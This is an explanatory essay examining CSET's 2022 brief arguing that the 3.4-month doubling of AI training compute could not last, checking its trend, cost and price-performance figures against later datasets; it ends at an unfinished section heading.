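# CSET's 2022 argument that the growth of AI training compute could not last

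## The growth of AI training compute and the CSET brief that called it unsustainable

In *AI and Compute*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022) calculated that by June 2026 training a single leading AI model would cost more than the gross domestic product of the United States. The figure depended on the computing used for the largest models continuing to grow as fast as it had between 2012 and 2018, at unchanged prices. Lohn and Musser thought such spending "highly unlikely" and gave the figure as a reason to expect the growth trend to break within two to three years at the latest, well before 2026.

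The CSET brief matters because researchers had improved AI for most of the preceding decade largely by using more computing power. If that was about to become unaffordable, progress would have to come from other methods, and governments that wanted to encourage it would need to fund something other than computers.

### Units

Modern AI systems are neural networks, large collections of numbers (parameters) that a computer adjusts repeatedly as it works through examples. Almost all of that work is addition and multiplication. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, counts only the training of the final version of a system. It excludes trial runs and inference, the computing that a finished model needs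 each time somebody uses it.

The totals are so large that researchers usually give them in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Like the kilowatt-hour, the unit multiplies a rate by a time to give a quantity.

According to Lohn and Musser, a standard laptop needs about a year to perform one petaFLOPS-day of computation. Training GPT-3, the text generator that OpenAI released in 2020, took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, or about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The laptop would have needed about 3,600 years to do this. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that was the world's fastest when Lohn and Musser wrote, would have needed a little over eight days.

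Developers train large models on accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic of machine learning. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first built for video games. Google makes its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU). An accelerator never reaches its advertised speed for long, partly because it spends time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of the advertised speed that a training run achieves, and Lohn and Musser put its practical upper limit at roughly 30 to 50 percent.

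The last term is doubling time, the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. A quantity that doubles every two years grows by about 41 percent in a year, while one that doubles every 3.4 months grows more than elevenfold.

### How OpenAI measured the trend

The 3.4-month figure comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. It was Hernandez's first project at OpenAI, according to Hernandez's interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*. Amodei and Hernandez took AI progress to have three inputs: better algorithms, more data and more computing. They picked computing because it was the one they could count. They counted it per model, rather than per chip or per datacentre, because they thought the compute behind a single model was most likely to track how powerful the best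 models were.

Their chart included only results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough published detail to estimate that compute. Fifteen systems qualified. The earliest was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that beat older, hand-designed systems by a wide margin and set off the present interest in neural networks. The latest were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against themselves.

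Because of this selection, the line describes the most compute-hungry well-known projects and is weak evidence about AI research in general. Amodei and Hernandez acknowledged this. A later copy of the post, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, lists important results that needed very little compute. One of them, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer network design used in GPT-3, needed just 0.089 petaFLOPS-days.

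Amodei and Hernandez estimated the compute used in a training run in two ways. Where a paper described the network fully, they counted operations directly. They took the number of add-and-multiply pairs the network performs on one example and doubled it, because each pair is two operations. They then tripled the result, because training runs each example forward through the network and then backward to work out the corrections, which together take about three times as many operations as the forward pass alone. Finally, they multiplied by the number of examples and the number of times each was used in training.

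When a paper gave less detail, they estimated training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the advertised speed of each chip, the days of training and an assumed utilisation rate. For GPUs they usually assumed 33 percent, based on OpenAI's own experience.

AlexNet allows both. Its creators trained it for five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 0.00158 petaFLOPS, so the hardware method gives

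2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaFLOPS-days,

after a little rounding on OpenAI's part. For the direct count, the network saw 1.2 million images 90 times each, at 0.75 billion add-and-multiply pairs per image, which OpenAI worked out as 0.0054 petaFLOPS-days. On the laptop of the earlier comparison, that is about two days' work. Hernandez described AlexNet's hardware as more or less somebody's souped-up gaming computer.

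OpenAI published both estimates for a few other systems too:

| System | Task | Counting operations (petaFLOPS-days) | From GPU time (petaFLOPS-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | Image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | Speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Automated network design | 22 | 31 |

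The widest gap, for Neural Architecture Search, is about 40 percent, which is within the factor of two to three that Amodei and Hernandez aimed for. In most cases they also checked with the people who had built the system. Because the trend line rises roughly tenfold a year, an error of a factor of three moves a point by only five or six months.

The rise itself was more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, which took a little over five years. Multiplying up from AlexNet puts the top of the chart at 1,700 petaFLOPS-days or more. At a two-year doubling, OpenAI noted, the same period would have brought a sevenfold increase. (The first version of the post had slightly different numbers. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves the old wording, with a doubling time of 3.5 months, and a comparison with an 18-month doubling that would have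 given a twelvefold rise. The fitted line was 3.43 months all along.)

Faster chips explain only part of the growth. Amodei and Hernandez credited it mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Between 2012 and 2014, most of the results on the chart used one to eight GPUs. In the next two years, the large ones used 10 to 100, and each GPU was about five times as fast. After that, new training methods, TPUs and faster connections between chips raised the limit again. Hernandez said computing grew faster than the other inputs because AI developers could buy chips that the world already had in large numbers for other uses, such as running games, whereas training a researcher takes years.

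In 2019, Girish Sastry and others at OpenAI extended the analysis to older systems, going back to the perceptron of 1959, a very early neural network. Their estimates for these systems are rougher, accurate only to an order of magnitude. They found that training compute doubled about every two years until 2012 and much faster after that. The earlier rate is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

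Later researchers with more data also found the bend, though a gentler one. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used 123 systems and found a doubling time of about six months from 2010 on. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports growth of 4.1 times a year since 2010, which is nearly the same rate.

### CSET and the two authors

CSET is a policy research organisation within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington. It opened in early 2019 with a $55 million grant from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy Project. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, Matheny argued that the centre was needed because demand for AI policy analysis had grown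 much faster than supply. Three years later, CSET had 53 full-time staff, and Congress had invited its experts to testify a dozen times. The natural readers of a CSET brief are therefore officials and congressional aides who have budgets to consider. Lohn and Musser wrote for them, explaining what a GPU is and comparing costs with those of public projects such as the Apollo programme.

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser worked on CSET's CyberAI project, which studies AI and computer security. Lohn, a senior fellow, has a doctorate in electrical engineering and worked on materials and nanotechnology at Sandia National Laboratories, NASA and Hewlett Packard Labs before researching AI and cybersecurity at the RAND Corporation, according to CSET's profile page, *Andrew Lohn*. Lohn later served on the staff of the National Security Council and was leading the CyberAI project by April 2026, according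 to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Drew Lohn Bio* (2026). Musser, a research analyst, had a Georgetown degree in government with a focus on political theory, according to CSET's page on Musser, and left in 2023.

In their acknowledgments, they thank several people whose research the argument uses. Sastry had extended OpenAI's trend back to 1959. Jared Kaplan had worked out equations for how much compute a language model of a given size needs. Deepak Narayanan had studied how to train one model across thousands of GPUs, and Neil Thompson had already warned that deep learning's demand for computing was outgrowing the hardware.

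Lohn and Musser asked how much longer the growth that OpenAI had measured could continue, given the cost of renting computing power. They use "unsustainable" to mean only that the trend cannot continue. They discuss carbon emissions in an endnote, but their argument does not depend on them.

### The argument in outline

The reasoning runs from a measured trend to advice for governments in six steps.

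1. Training compute for the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Lohn and Musser took the doubling to have continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, and they extended the line forward.

2. They turned compute into money at the price of renting Google's TPUs through its cloud service, about $450 for one petaFLOPS-day. By the end of 2021 the trend line stood at just over a million petaFLOPS-days, so a model on the line would have cost more than $450 million to train.

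3. They then looked for the most that anyone might pay. They set the rising cost against large scientific projects, then Apollo, and finally the whole US economy. About sixteen doublings separate $450 million from US GDP, and at 3.4 months each those take four and a half years. Cheaper computing would help surprisingly little: even if a dollar bought twice as much every two years, the line would cross GDP less than a year later.

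4. Money cannot buy chips that do not exist. On Lohn and Musser's estimate of supply, a model on the trend line at the end of 2025 would need every accelerator in every cloud datacentre for three years.

5. The chips also have to work together. The largest models no longer fit on one processor, so developers spread a single model over hundreds of them, and each has to pass its results to others. As the number grows, the traffic between processors can hold up the computation itself.

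6. If compute cannot keep growing at this rate, progress will depend more on efficient algorithms, better hardware and models tailored to particular problems. Those depend on skilled people. Lohn and Musser therefore advised US policymakers to put talent ahead of outspending rivals on computing power, and to keep the field open to researchers with small budgets.

The obstacles in steps 3 to 5 are separate. A government with unlimited money could still run out of chips, and one with unlimited chips would still have to get them all to work on the same model. Lohn and Musser could therefore leave open which of the three was most pressing, and they noted that experts might disagree. They claimed that developers could not overcome all three well enough to keep up the previous decade's pace of growth.

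The CSET brief predicted that the growth in compute would slow, and suggested that the slowdown had already begun. It did not predict that the growth would end abruptly or that AI progress would halt.

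## Whether compute was still doubling every 3.4 months in 2022

OpenAI fitted the 3.4-month doubling to models that appeared no later than December 2017. To estimate what a model would cost in 2022 or 2026, Lohn and Musser had to assume that the doubling had continued. They wrote in their introduction that it had done so "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3. But when they priced GPT-3 a few pages later, they put the trend line at 20,000 petaFLOPS-days on the day the model came out, compared with the roughly 3,600 that GPT-3 had taken.

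That shortfall is about two and a half doublings, which makes GPT-3 eight months late. The gap is easy to overlook on a chart where each gridline marks a factor of ten or more, and other people also took GPT-3 as confirmation of the trend. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the trend as having "held steady" because GPT-3 landed in the predicted range of thousands of petaFLOPS-days.

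The gap was much wider by the end of 2021, when the trend line had passed a million petaFLOPS-days. The record-setting models that Sevilla and colleagues tracked had reached about 10^24 FLOP by early 2022, or 11,600 petaFLOPS-days, roughly one percent of the trend line's value.

### The slowdown in the CSET brief's own figures

Lohn and Musser knew that recent models were falling behind the 3.4-month doubling trend, and pointed to GPT-3, which was below the trend line. For a newer comparison, the obvious candidate was Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters that Microsoft and Nvidia, the leading maker of datacentre GPUs, announced in October 2021. Its developers had published the size of their computer cluster but not how long they ran it, so outsiders could not work out the training compute.

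Lohn and Musser therefore used a planning estimate from five months earlier, in which the same developers had calculated that a trillion-parameter model would need 42,000 petaFLOPS-days. If somebody had released such a model in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the trend line. This test favored the trend, since nobody had released a model that large and the largest new one was about half that size.

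They also noted that GPT-4 had been slow to arrive, but suggested this might be because OpenAI had turned its attention to adapting GPT-3 for commercial products such as Codex, which writes computer code.

The CSET brief concludes that the trend "may have already started to slow down", and at one point asks whether it was still continuing at all. The brief is therefore inconsistent, since it treats the trend as lasting up to GPT-3 but also says that GPT-3 fell below it. The extrapolation to 2026 assumes that the trend held up to GPT-3, while the claim that the growth was unsustainable does not depend on which account is right.

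### Measuring GPT-3 against AlphaGo Zero

The shortfall looks far worse with a different starting point. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, gives the compute for AlphaGo Zero, the largest model on OpenAI's chart, as 1,860 petaFLOPS-days. The AI laboratory DeepMind published that system in October 2017. GPT-3 followed 31 months later, in May 2020, with 3,640 petaFLOPS-days. Over the same 31 months,

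- actual growth was 3,640 ÷ 1,860 ≈ 2, or one doubling;
- growth on trend would have been 31 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 9 doublings, which is a factor of about 500 and would have meant a model of some 950,000 petaFLOPS-days.

GPT-3 fell short by a factor of about 260 when measured from AlphaGo Zero, but was only 5.5 times below the trend line. Both figures are correct. They differ because the line was fitted through the middle of the data points, and AlphaGo Zero was far above it. The line reached 20,000 petaFLOPS-days when GPT-3 was released. Nine doublings earlier, in October 2017, it was at about 40, and AlphaGo Zero used nearly fifty times as much. GPT-3 could therefore be fairly close to the line even though the record had hardly risen in two and a half years.

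The CSET brief's summary includes a figure that allows a third check. Lohn and Musser wrote there that one of the largest models, released in 2020, had used 600,000 times more computing power than AlexNet, which is about 19 doublings. AlexNet dates from September 2012, 92 months before GPT-3, so compute doubled every 4.8 months on average between the two. Doubling every 3.4 months would have meant 27 doublings, an increase of more than a hundred-million-fold.

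### Lyzhov's argument that the trend had ended

Nine months before the CSET brief, Alex Lyzhov argued in a LessWrong post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. Lyzhov extended OpenAI's chart with estimates for the large experiments that had come out since. Most of these estimates used OpenAI's hardware method, with the same assumed utilisation of 33 percent.

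Hardly any model had used more training compute than AlphaGo Zero. Meena, a Google chatbot trained for 30 days on a machine with 2,048 processor cores, used slightly less, at 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest version of Image GPT, an OpenAI model that generates pictures, used about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. GPT-3 used the most, but by Lyzhov's estimates this was only about 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

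Lyzhov counted less than one doubling of the record between 2018 and 2021, against about ten between 2015 and 2018. Getting back to the trend line would have required an experiment with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3. (The CSET brief's version of the line gives about 40 times for the same month. With a line this steep, a small difference in where one draws it makes a difference of that order.)

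One estimate caused an argument in the comments. AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the video game StarCraft II, consisted of a league of agents that trained by playing each other. Lyzhov had calculated

12 agents × 44 days × 86,400 seconds × 32 TPUs × 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.33 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP,

about the same as AlphaGo Zero. A commenter called Bucky pointed to an earlier calculation on the forum with 600 agents, 14 days, 16 TPUs per agent and 50 percent utilisation. That one gave 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 28,000 petaFLOPS-days. If it was right, AlphaStar had used far more compute than GPT-3 and the trend was roughly on course.

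The two calculations relied on different documents. According to DeepMind's first blog post about AlphaStar, the league ran for 14 days with 16 TPUs for each agent. Lyzhov thought it a mistake to multiply this by 600, because new agents joined the league over time and the old ones stayed only as fixed opponents. DeepMind's later paper in *Nature*, which another commenter quoted, supports Lyzhov's inputs. It described a bigger training run much more clearly, with twelve agents each trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days.

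About two years later, Robi Rahman found that Lyzhov had made a mistake in the other direction by confusing TPU chips with TPU boards, which carry several chips each. The correct figure for AlphaStar was 6 × 10^22 FLOP. AlphaStar had therefore used far less training compute than AlphaGo Zero, which made Lyzhov's case stronger than it had first appeared.

The high and low estimates of AlphaStar's training compute differ by a factor of 40, far more than the error OpenAI had allowed for. Only a handful of projects set records between 2018 and 2021, so misreading one blog post was enough to make the trend appear to continue.

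In a comment, Lyzhov passed on the writer Gwern's suggestion that disruptions to supply and demand had partly caused the slowdown, in which case growth might pick up again.

### A larger dataset

In February 2022, a month after the CSET brief, Sevilla and colleagues published compute estimates for 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's original 15. Most of the systems come from papers that advanced the state of the art and met a test of importance, such as having more than 1,000 citations. The researchers used their own judgement for systems from 2020 onward, which had not had time to collect citations.

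They fitted lines to various parts of the data. To estimate the uncertainty in each result, they refitted each line 1,000 times to random resamples of the models, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random number between one half and two. The table gives the range that contained 95 percent of the results. "Large-scale" models are those with exceptionally high compute for their date.

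| Models | Period | Number of models | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sept 2012 – Feb 2022 | 93 | 5.7 | 4.9–6.8 |
| All | Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | 31 | 3.7 | 2.8–6.2 |
| All | Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | 62 | 4.5 | 3.3–7.1 |
| Regular-scale | Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | 24 | 4.5 | 3.2–7.8 |
| Regular-scale | Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | 47 | 4.2 | 3.1–6.0 |
| Large-scale | Sept 2015 – Dec 2017 | 7 | 3.0 | 2.1–3.5 |
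| Large-scale | Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | 15 | 8.7 | 5.4–14.6 |
| Large-scale | Sept 2015 – Feb 2022 | 19 | 10.7 | 7.8–27.2 |

OpenAI's figure seems to have been correct for the period it measured. With twice as many models, the doubling time from AlexNet to AlphaZero is 3.7 months, and 3.4 is well within the interval. Over the whole decade, the doubling time is 5.7 months, and the interval excludes 3.4. Lennart Heim, one of the paper's authors, had already found a similar doubling time of 6.2 months from 2012 to mid-2021 in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021). That figure was public four months before the CSET brief came out.

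In the first three rows, the doubling time for the whole decade is longer than for either half. This is possible because the trend lines for the two halves don't meet. The line through the earlier models ends in December 2017 at about 10^21 FLOP, and the line through the later ones starts in the same month at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. A few enormous projects had raised the end of the first line.

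Sevilla and colleagues considered two explanations for the difference between their result and OpenAI's. The simpler is that a single trend slowed after 2017. In the figures for all models, the doubling time rose only slightly, from 3.7 months to 4.5, and the two intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance.

The alternative is that there were two trends. In late 2015, starting with the first AlphaGo, a few large companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as everybody else. The compute used to train other models kept doubling every four to five months. OpenAI's chart would then have had ordinary models at one end and the large companies' models at the other, so the line through them would have been steeper than the growth of the ordinary models.

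They preferred the second explanation because a single trend had failed to predict what happened after 2017, as Lyzhov had shown, and a sudden increase in funding would account for the jump. They acknowledged that they had first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chosen a numerical cutoff that reproduced their choice. Lower cutoffs enlarged the group from 20 models to 32 but lengthened its doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the slow growth of the largest models does not seem to depend on the exact cutoff.

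### The AlphaGo problem

The answer may depend on two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 using far more compute than other models of the time. OpenAI's chart, which stopped at the end of that year, includes AlphaGo Zero but not AlphaGo Master. AlphaGo Zero comes near the end of that chart's trend line and makes it steeper. In the large-scale group, both systems come near the beginning of the trend line and make it flatter. AlphaGo Zero could therefore explain part of the very fast growth that OpenAI measured, and the two systems together could explain much of the apparent stall afterwards.

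Sevilla and colleagues tested this on record-setting models, meaning those that used more compute than any before them. With the two AlphaGo systems included, the doubling time from 2016 to 2022 was 8.5 months in their table and about a year in their text. Without them it was 7.5 months, and the fitted line accounted for 93 percent of the variation rather than 66 percent. The compute used by record-setting models had doubled every 7.2 months between 2009 and 2016. So without the two systems, growth slowed little, and compute jumped in late 2015 but grew at about the same rate before and after.

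Each of these lines rests on seven to nine models, and the researchers warned that outliers easily dominate a fit to record-breakers. Still, there is reason to treat the AlphaGo systems as exceptional. The paper cites rough estimates that AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million and that GPT-3, almost three years later, cost $4.6 million. Sevilla and colleagues thought the publicity might have justified spending so much on a Go player. A company that wants to win a famous match sets its budget for different reasons than one that wants a product to sell, so its spending is a poor guide to what the next developer will do.

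Whether or not the two systems are counted, the training compute of the largest models was not doubling every 3.4 months when Lohn and Musser were writing. With the two systems included, compute grew very fast until 2017, and then its growth slowed sharply. Without them, it had been doubling about every seven months all along, apart from the jump.

### What a slower doubling does to the argument

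Lohn and Musser were writing about the most compute-intensive models, so the most relevant doubling times are those for record-setting and large-scale models, which range from 7.5 to 10.7 months. The 5.7-month figure is for notable models in general.

Lohn and Musser said in the CSET brief that the 3.4-month doubling trend could not last and might already have ended. Evidence from Lyzhov and from Sevilla and colleagues suggests that it had ended about four years earlier, which makes the brief's main claim right but less useful as a forecast.

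The calendar dates are less reliable, because they all depend on the doubling time and on where the trend line stood at the end of 2021. The line implied a $450 million model by then, but nobody had come close to building one. The sixteen doublings from $450 million to US GDP would take four and a half years at 3.4 months each, but ten years at 7.5 months and about fourteen at 10.7. Real models also needed six or seven doublings to reach $450 million, which would make the dates later still.

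The cause of the apparent slowdown is also unclear. Lohn and Musser expected cost, chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating many processors to end the trend. Sevilla and colleagues listed nearly the same obstacles as possible reasons for the slower growth of large-scale models: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the engineering needed to split a model across many machines, and limited budgets. But they also suggested that companies might have trained large models without publishing them, in which case some of the slowdown would only reflect missing data.

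Cost is a doubtful explanation for a slowdown as early as 2018. OpenAI estimated at the time that the hardware used for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and GPT-3 was not much more expensive. The companies involved could have paid many times that, so they could still increase their spending once they had a reason to.

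## Turning the compute trend into dollars

Lohn and Musser based their price of $450 per petaFLOPS-day on what Google charged to rent a TPU v3. They calculated that, at its advertised top speed, a TPU v3 would take about 57 hours to do one petaFLOPS-day of computation.

The speed and the hourly rent follow from those two numbers. Hardware that needs 57 hours instead of 24 runs at 24 ÷ 57 ≈ 0.42 petaFLOPS. The rent is $450 ÷ 57 ≈ $8 an hour. (At that speed, it must be a board with several TPU chips.) If the rent is exactly $8, a petaFLOPS-day costs $457, and this slightly higher price reproduces nearly all of their figures:

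| Model | Training compute (petaFLOPS-days) | Cost at $457 each | Lohn and Musser's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,600 | $1.65 million | $1.65 million |
| Trend line when GPT-3 came out | 20,000 | $9.1 million | $9.4 million |
| Nvidia's planned trillion-parameter model | 42,000 | $19.2 million | $19.2 million |
| Trend line at the end of 2021 | just over 1,000,000 | just over $457 million | over $450 million |

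The small mismatch in the second row probably comes from rounding the trend line's value to 20,000.

### Why $450 is both too low and too high

Lohn and Musser chose low figures to avoid overstating how fast costs were rising. Their estimate of $1.65 million for GPT-3 assumed full utilisation. At the more realistic 30 to 50 percent, it would have cost between $3.3 million and $5.5 million. They acknowledged in a footnote that a $4.6 million estimate by Chuan Li of the GPU company Lambda Labs was "probably more accurate" than theirs. If utilisation accounts for the whole difference between the two estimates, it was about 36 percent.

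They also priced only the final training run. Their estimate leaves out the cost of generating and preparing data, trial runs, failed attempts, and inference. They cite an Nvidia claim that inference takes up as much as 80 to 90 percent of the compute in AI applications.

Renting, however, raises the price, because a cloud provider charges more than its own costs. Lohn and Musser thought this mattered little, since margins were fairly narrow and most large AI projects had used cloud providers anyway. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) assumes a 40 percent profit margin for the provider, and Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) treats cloud prices as an upper bound on the actual cost of a training run.

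These choices matter a lot for the cost of a single model, but much less for the date at which the trend line becomes unaffordable. Raising the price of the same work from $1.65 million to $4.6 million is a factor of 2.8, or about one and a half doublings, and compute on the trend line grows by that much in five months.

### What happens when computing gets cheaper

So far the price has stayed fixed. To let it fall, one needs a figure for price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys. Suppose that the compute of the largest models doubles every T(compute) months and price-performance doubles every T(price-performance) months. After t months, the largest model needs 2^(t/T(compute)) times as much compute as at the start, and each dollar buys 2^(t/T(price-performance)) times as much. Dividing one by the other gives the growth in cost, which is also exponential, with a doubling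 time given by

1/T(cost) = 1/T(compute) − 1/T(price-performance).

To find how many times cost doubles per year, subtract the yearly doublings in compute per dollar from the yearly doublings in compute. Compute on the trend line doubles about 3.5 times a year. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every four years, that subtracts a quarter of a doubling per year, so cost still doubles about 3.3 times a year.

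Lohn and Musser assumed that compute per dollar would double every four years in their main case and every two years in a faster one. They added in an endnote that even doubling every year would not sustain the trend. The table starts from the end of 2021 and from the date when, by their estimate, a single training run would cost more than US GDP if prices stayed fixed.

| Price-performance doubles every | Cost doubles every | Cost passes US GDP (formula) | Cost passes US GDP (Lohn and Musser) |
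|---|---|---|---|
| never | 3.4 months | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| 4 years | 3.7 months | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| 2 years | 4.0 months | March 2027 | May 2027 |
| 1 year | 4.7 months | April 2028 | "by the end of this decade" |

If prices start to fall a year earlier, at the end of 2020, the two-month difference in the third row disappears and the date in the second row is still November 2026. In the last row, the formula gives a date in 2028 with either starting point, so "the end of this decade" was cautious.

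The dates move so little because training compute grows much faster than price-performance improves. Price-performance would have to double every 3.4 months to keep the cost of the largest model constant. Doubling every year, which is faster than any of the measurements below, would offset only 28 percent of the growth rate.

Lohn and Musser were right that falling prices could not sustain a 3.4-month doubling in compute, but they make a big difference at the 7.5 to 10.7 months that the largest models were really taking. If price-performance doubles every two years, a 7.5-month doubling in compute becomes a 10.9-month doubling in cost, and a 10.7-month doubling becomes one of 19 months. If price-performance doubles every year, the cost in the 10.7-month case takes more than eight years to double.

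Epoch AI did the same subtraction in orders of magnitude instead of doublings. Compute for notable models had grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (about fivefold) and GPU price-performance by 0.12 (about 1.3-fold), which implies that cost grew by 0.58 a year. Epoch AI also estimated the cost of 124 systems individually and fitted a line through the estimates, which gave growth of 0.51 a year, or just over threefold. For the largest systems since late 2015, the fitted growth was only 0.2 a year, or 1.6-fold, again partly because of the two AlphaGo systems.

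### Had prices stopped falling in 2017?

Lohn and Musser suspected that computing was hardly getting cheaper. A Wikipedia list of the cheapest available computing showed no improvement after 2017. From archived price lists, they found that Amazon had not lowered its cloud GPU prices since at least 2017. Google had kept its prices the same since at least 2019, except for one chip that developers rarely use to train large models. They also found that Nvidia's A100 datacentre GPU, from 2020, offered only 5 percent more FLOPS per dollar than its V100, from 2017.

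The price lists are weak evidence because new chips that do more per dollar can make computing cheaper even if the rent on old chips never changes. The comparison between the V100 and the A100 therefore matters most, but it has a problem with precision.

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Lohn and Musser used the advertised speeds for 32-bit numbers, which were 14 to 16.4 teraFLOPS for the V100, depending on the version, and 19.5 for the A100. (A teraFLOPS is a thousandth of a petaFLOPS.) Google charged $2.48 an hour for the V100 and $2.94 for the A100. The A100 therefore provided between 0 and 18 percent more computing speed per dollar, and 5 percent is a fair middle value.

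But developers had largely stopped training big models entirely in 32-bit arithmetic. GPT-3 used 16 bits, as Lohn and Musser themselves pointed out. Since the V100, Nvidia's datacentre GPUs have had tensor cores, circuits that do nothing but multiply and add blocks of numbers, and at first these worked only at 16 bits. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, list 16-bit speeds of 125 teraFLOPS for the V100 and 312 for the A100. With the same two rents,

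(312 ÷ 2.94) ÷ (125 ÷ 2.48) ≈ 2.1,

so a dollar bought about twice as much 16-bit computation on the newer chip. That is a doubling in a little under three years, well inside the range of two to four years that Lohn and Musser used for their projections.

They knew about this gain, and wrote that lower precision had let Nvidia's newest processors train two to three times faster than in 2017. But they considered it a trick that was close to its limits, because a model gets worse once its numbers are too coarse. They were inconsistent, though. When they estimated how many chips the trend would need, they assumed each one ran at 163 teraFLOPS, a speed researchers had measured on A100s in real training. This is more than eight times the 32-bit speed they had used to judge the A100's value for money.

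At the measured 163 teraFLOPS, an A100 needs 147 hours for a petaFLOPS-day, which costs about $430 at $2.94 an hour. By the end of 2021, then, a developer could rent A100s, run them at a realistic speed and pay slightly less than Lohn and Musser's $450. Their figure was too low for GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on V100s, but about right for a model trained when the CSET brief came out.

Researchers have since measured price-performance over longer periods. Epoch AI looked at 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that price-performance doubled about every two and a half years. The doubling time was slightly shorter for the 26 GPUs that researchers had used for notable AI models, though this could be because laboratories had started to choose better chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 of Nvidia's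 datacentre GPUs, from the first in 2007 to the B300 of 2025. Their 16-bit speed grew by 62 percent a year and their launch price by 15 percent, so a dollar bought 41 percent more speed each year. In the older *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS*, AI Impacts estimated that the price of the cheapest 32-bit computation fell by 17 percent a year.

| Source | Chips | Precision | Price-performance doubles every |
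|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Cheapest GPUs up to 2019 | 32-bit | 3.8 years |
| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI | 91 of these GPUs | 16-bit | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 33 machine-learning chips, up to 2023 | 32-bit | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacentre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacentre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 2.0 years |
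| Epoch AI | AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | Adjusted for precision | 1.7 years |

Most of the later results are close to the fast end of Lohn and Musser's range, and the newest is slightly beyond it.

Researchers still disagree about how much numerical precision affects the trend. Bergal estimated in 2019, in work cited by Epoch AI, that price-performance doubled every 4.4 years at 32 bits but every 1.8 years for the fastest kind of 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI found almost no difference between the two precisions and suspected that Bergal's result depended on too few chips, only nine. Del Sozzo and colleagues do find a difference and argue that some earlier studies found slow 16-bit growth because they had not counted tensor cores together with ordinary 16-bit circuits. Comparisons of individual chips based on 32-bit figures can be badly misleading. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the consumer GPU with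 the best 32-bit value was an AMD card, but an Nvidia card gave about ten times as much for the money in 4-bit arithmetic.

Lohn and Musser's worry that gains from lower precision would run out was reasonable. Nvidia has since gone down to 8 and then 4 bits, and Del Sozzo and colleagues also think it implausible that this can continue. But the newest measurement in the table, from Epoch AI, excludes these gains. It multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long counts as no faster. Even without gains from lower precision, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more computing each year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and does roughly 200 times as much work.

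These gains came unevenly. Price-performance improved by only about 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. AI Impacts noticed the same pattern in 2019, when it compared the stall at the time with one between 2009 and 2011 and warned that neither had to mean a lasting slowdown. Lohn and Musser may have been writing during a similar stall.

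The mistake does not undermine CSET's argument. With price-performance doubling every 1.7 years, the cost of a model on the trend line would double every 4.1 months instead of every 3.4, and would still pass US GDP around the middle of 2027.

### What training runs cost their developers

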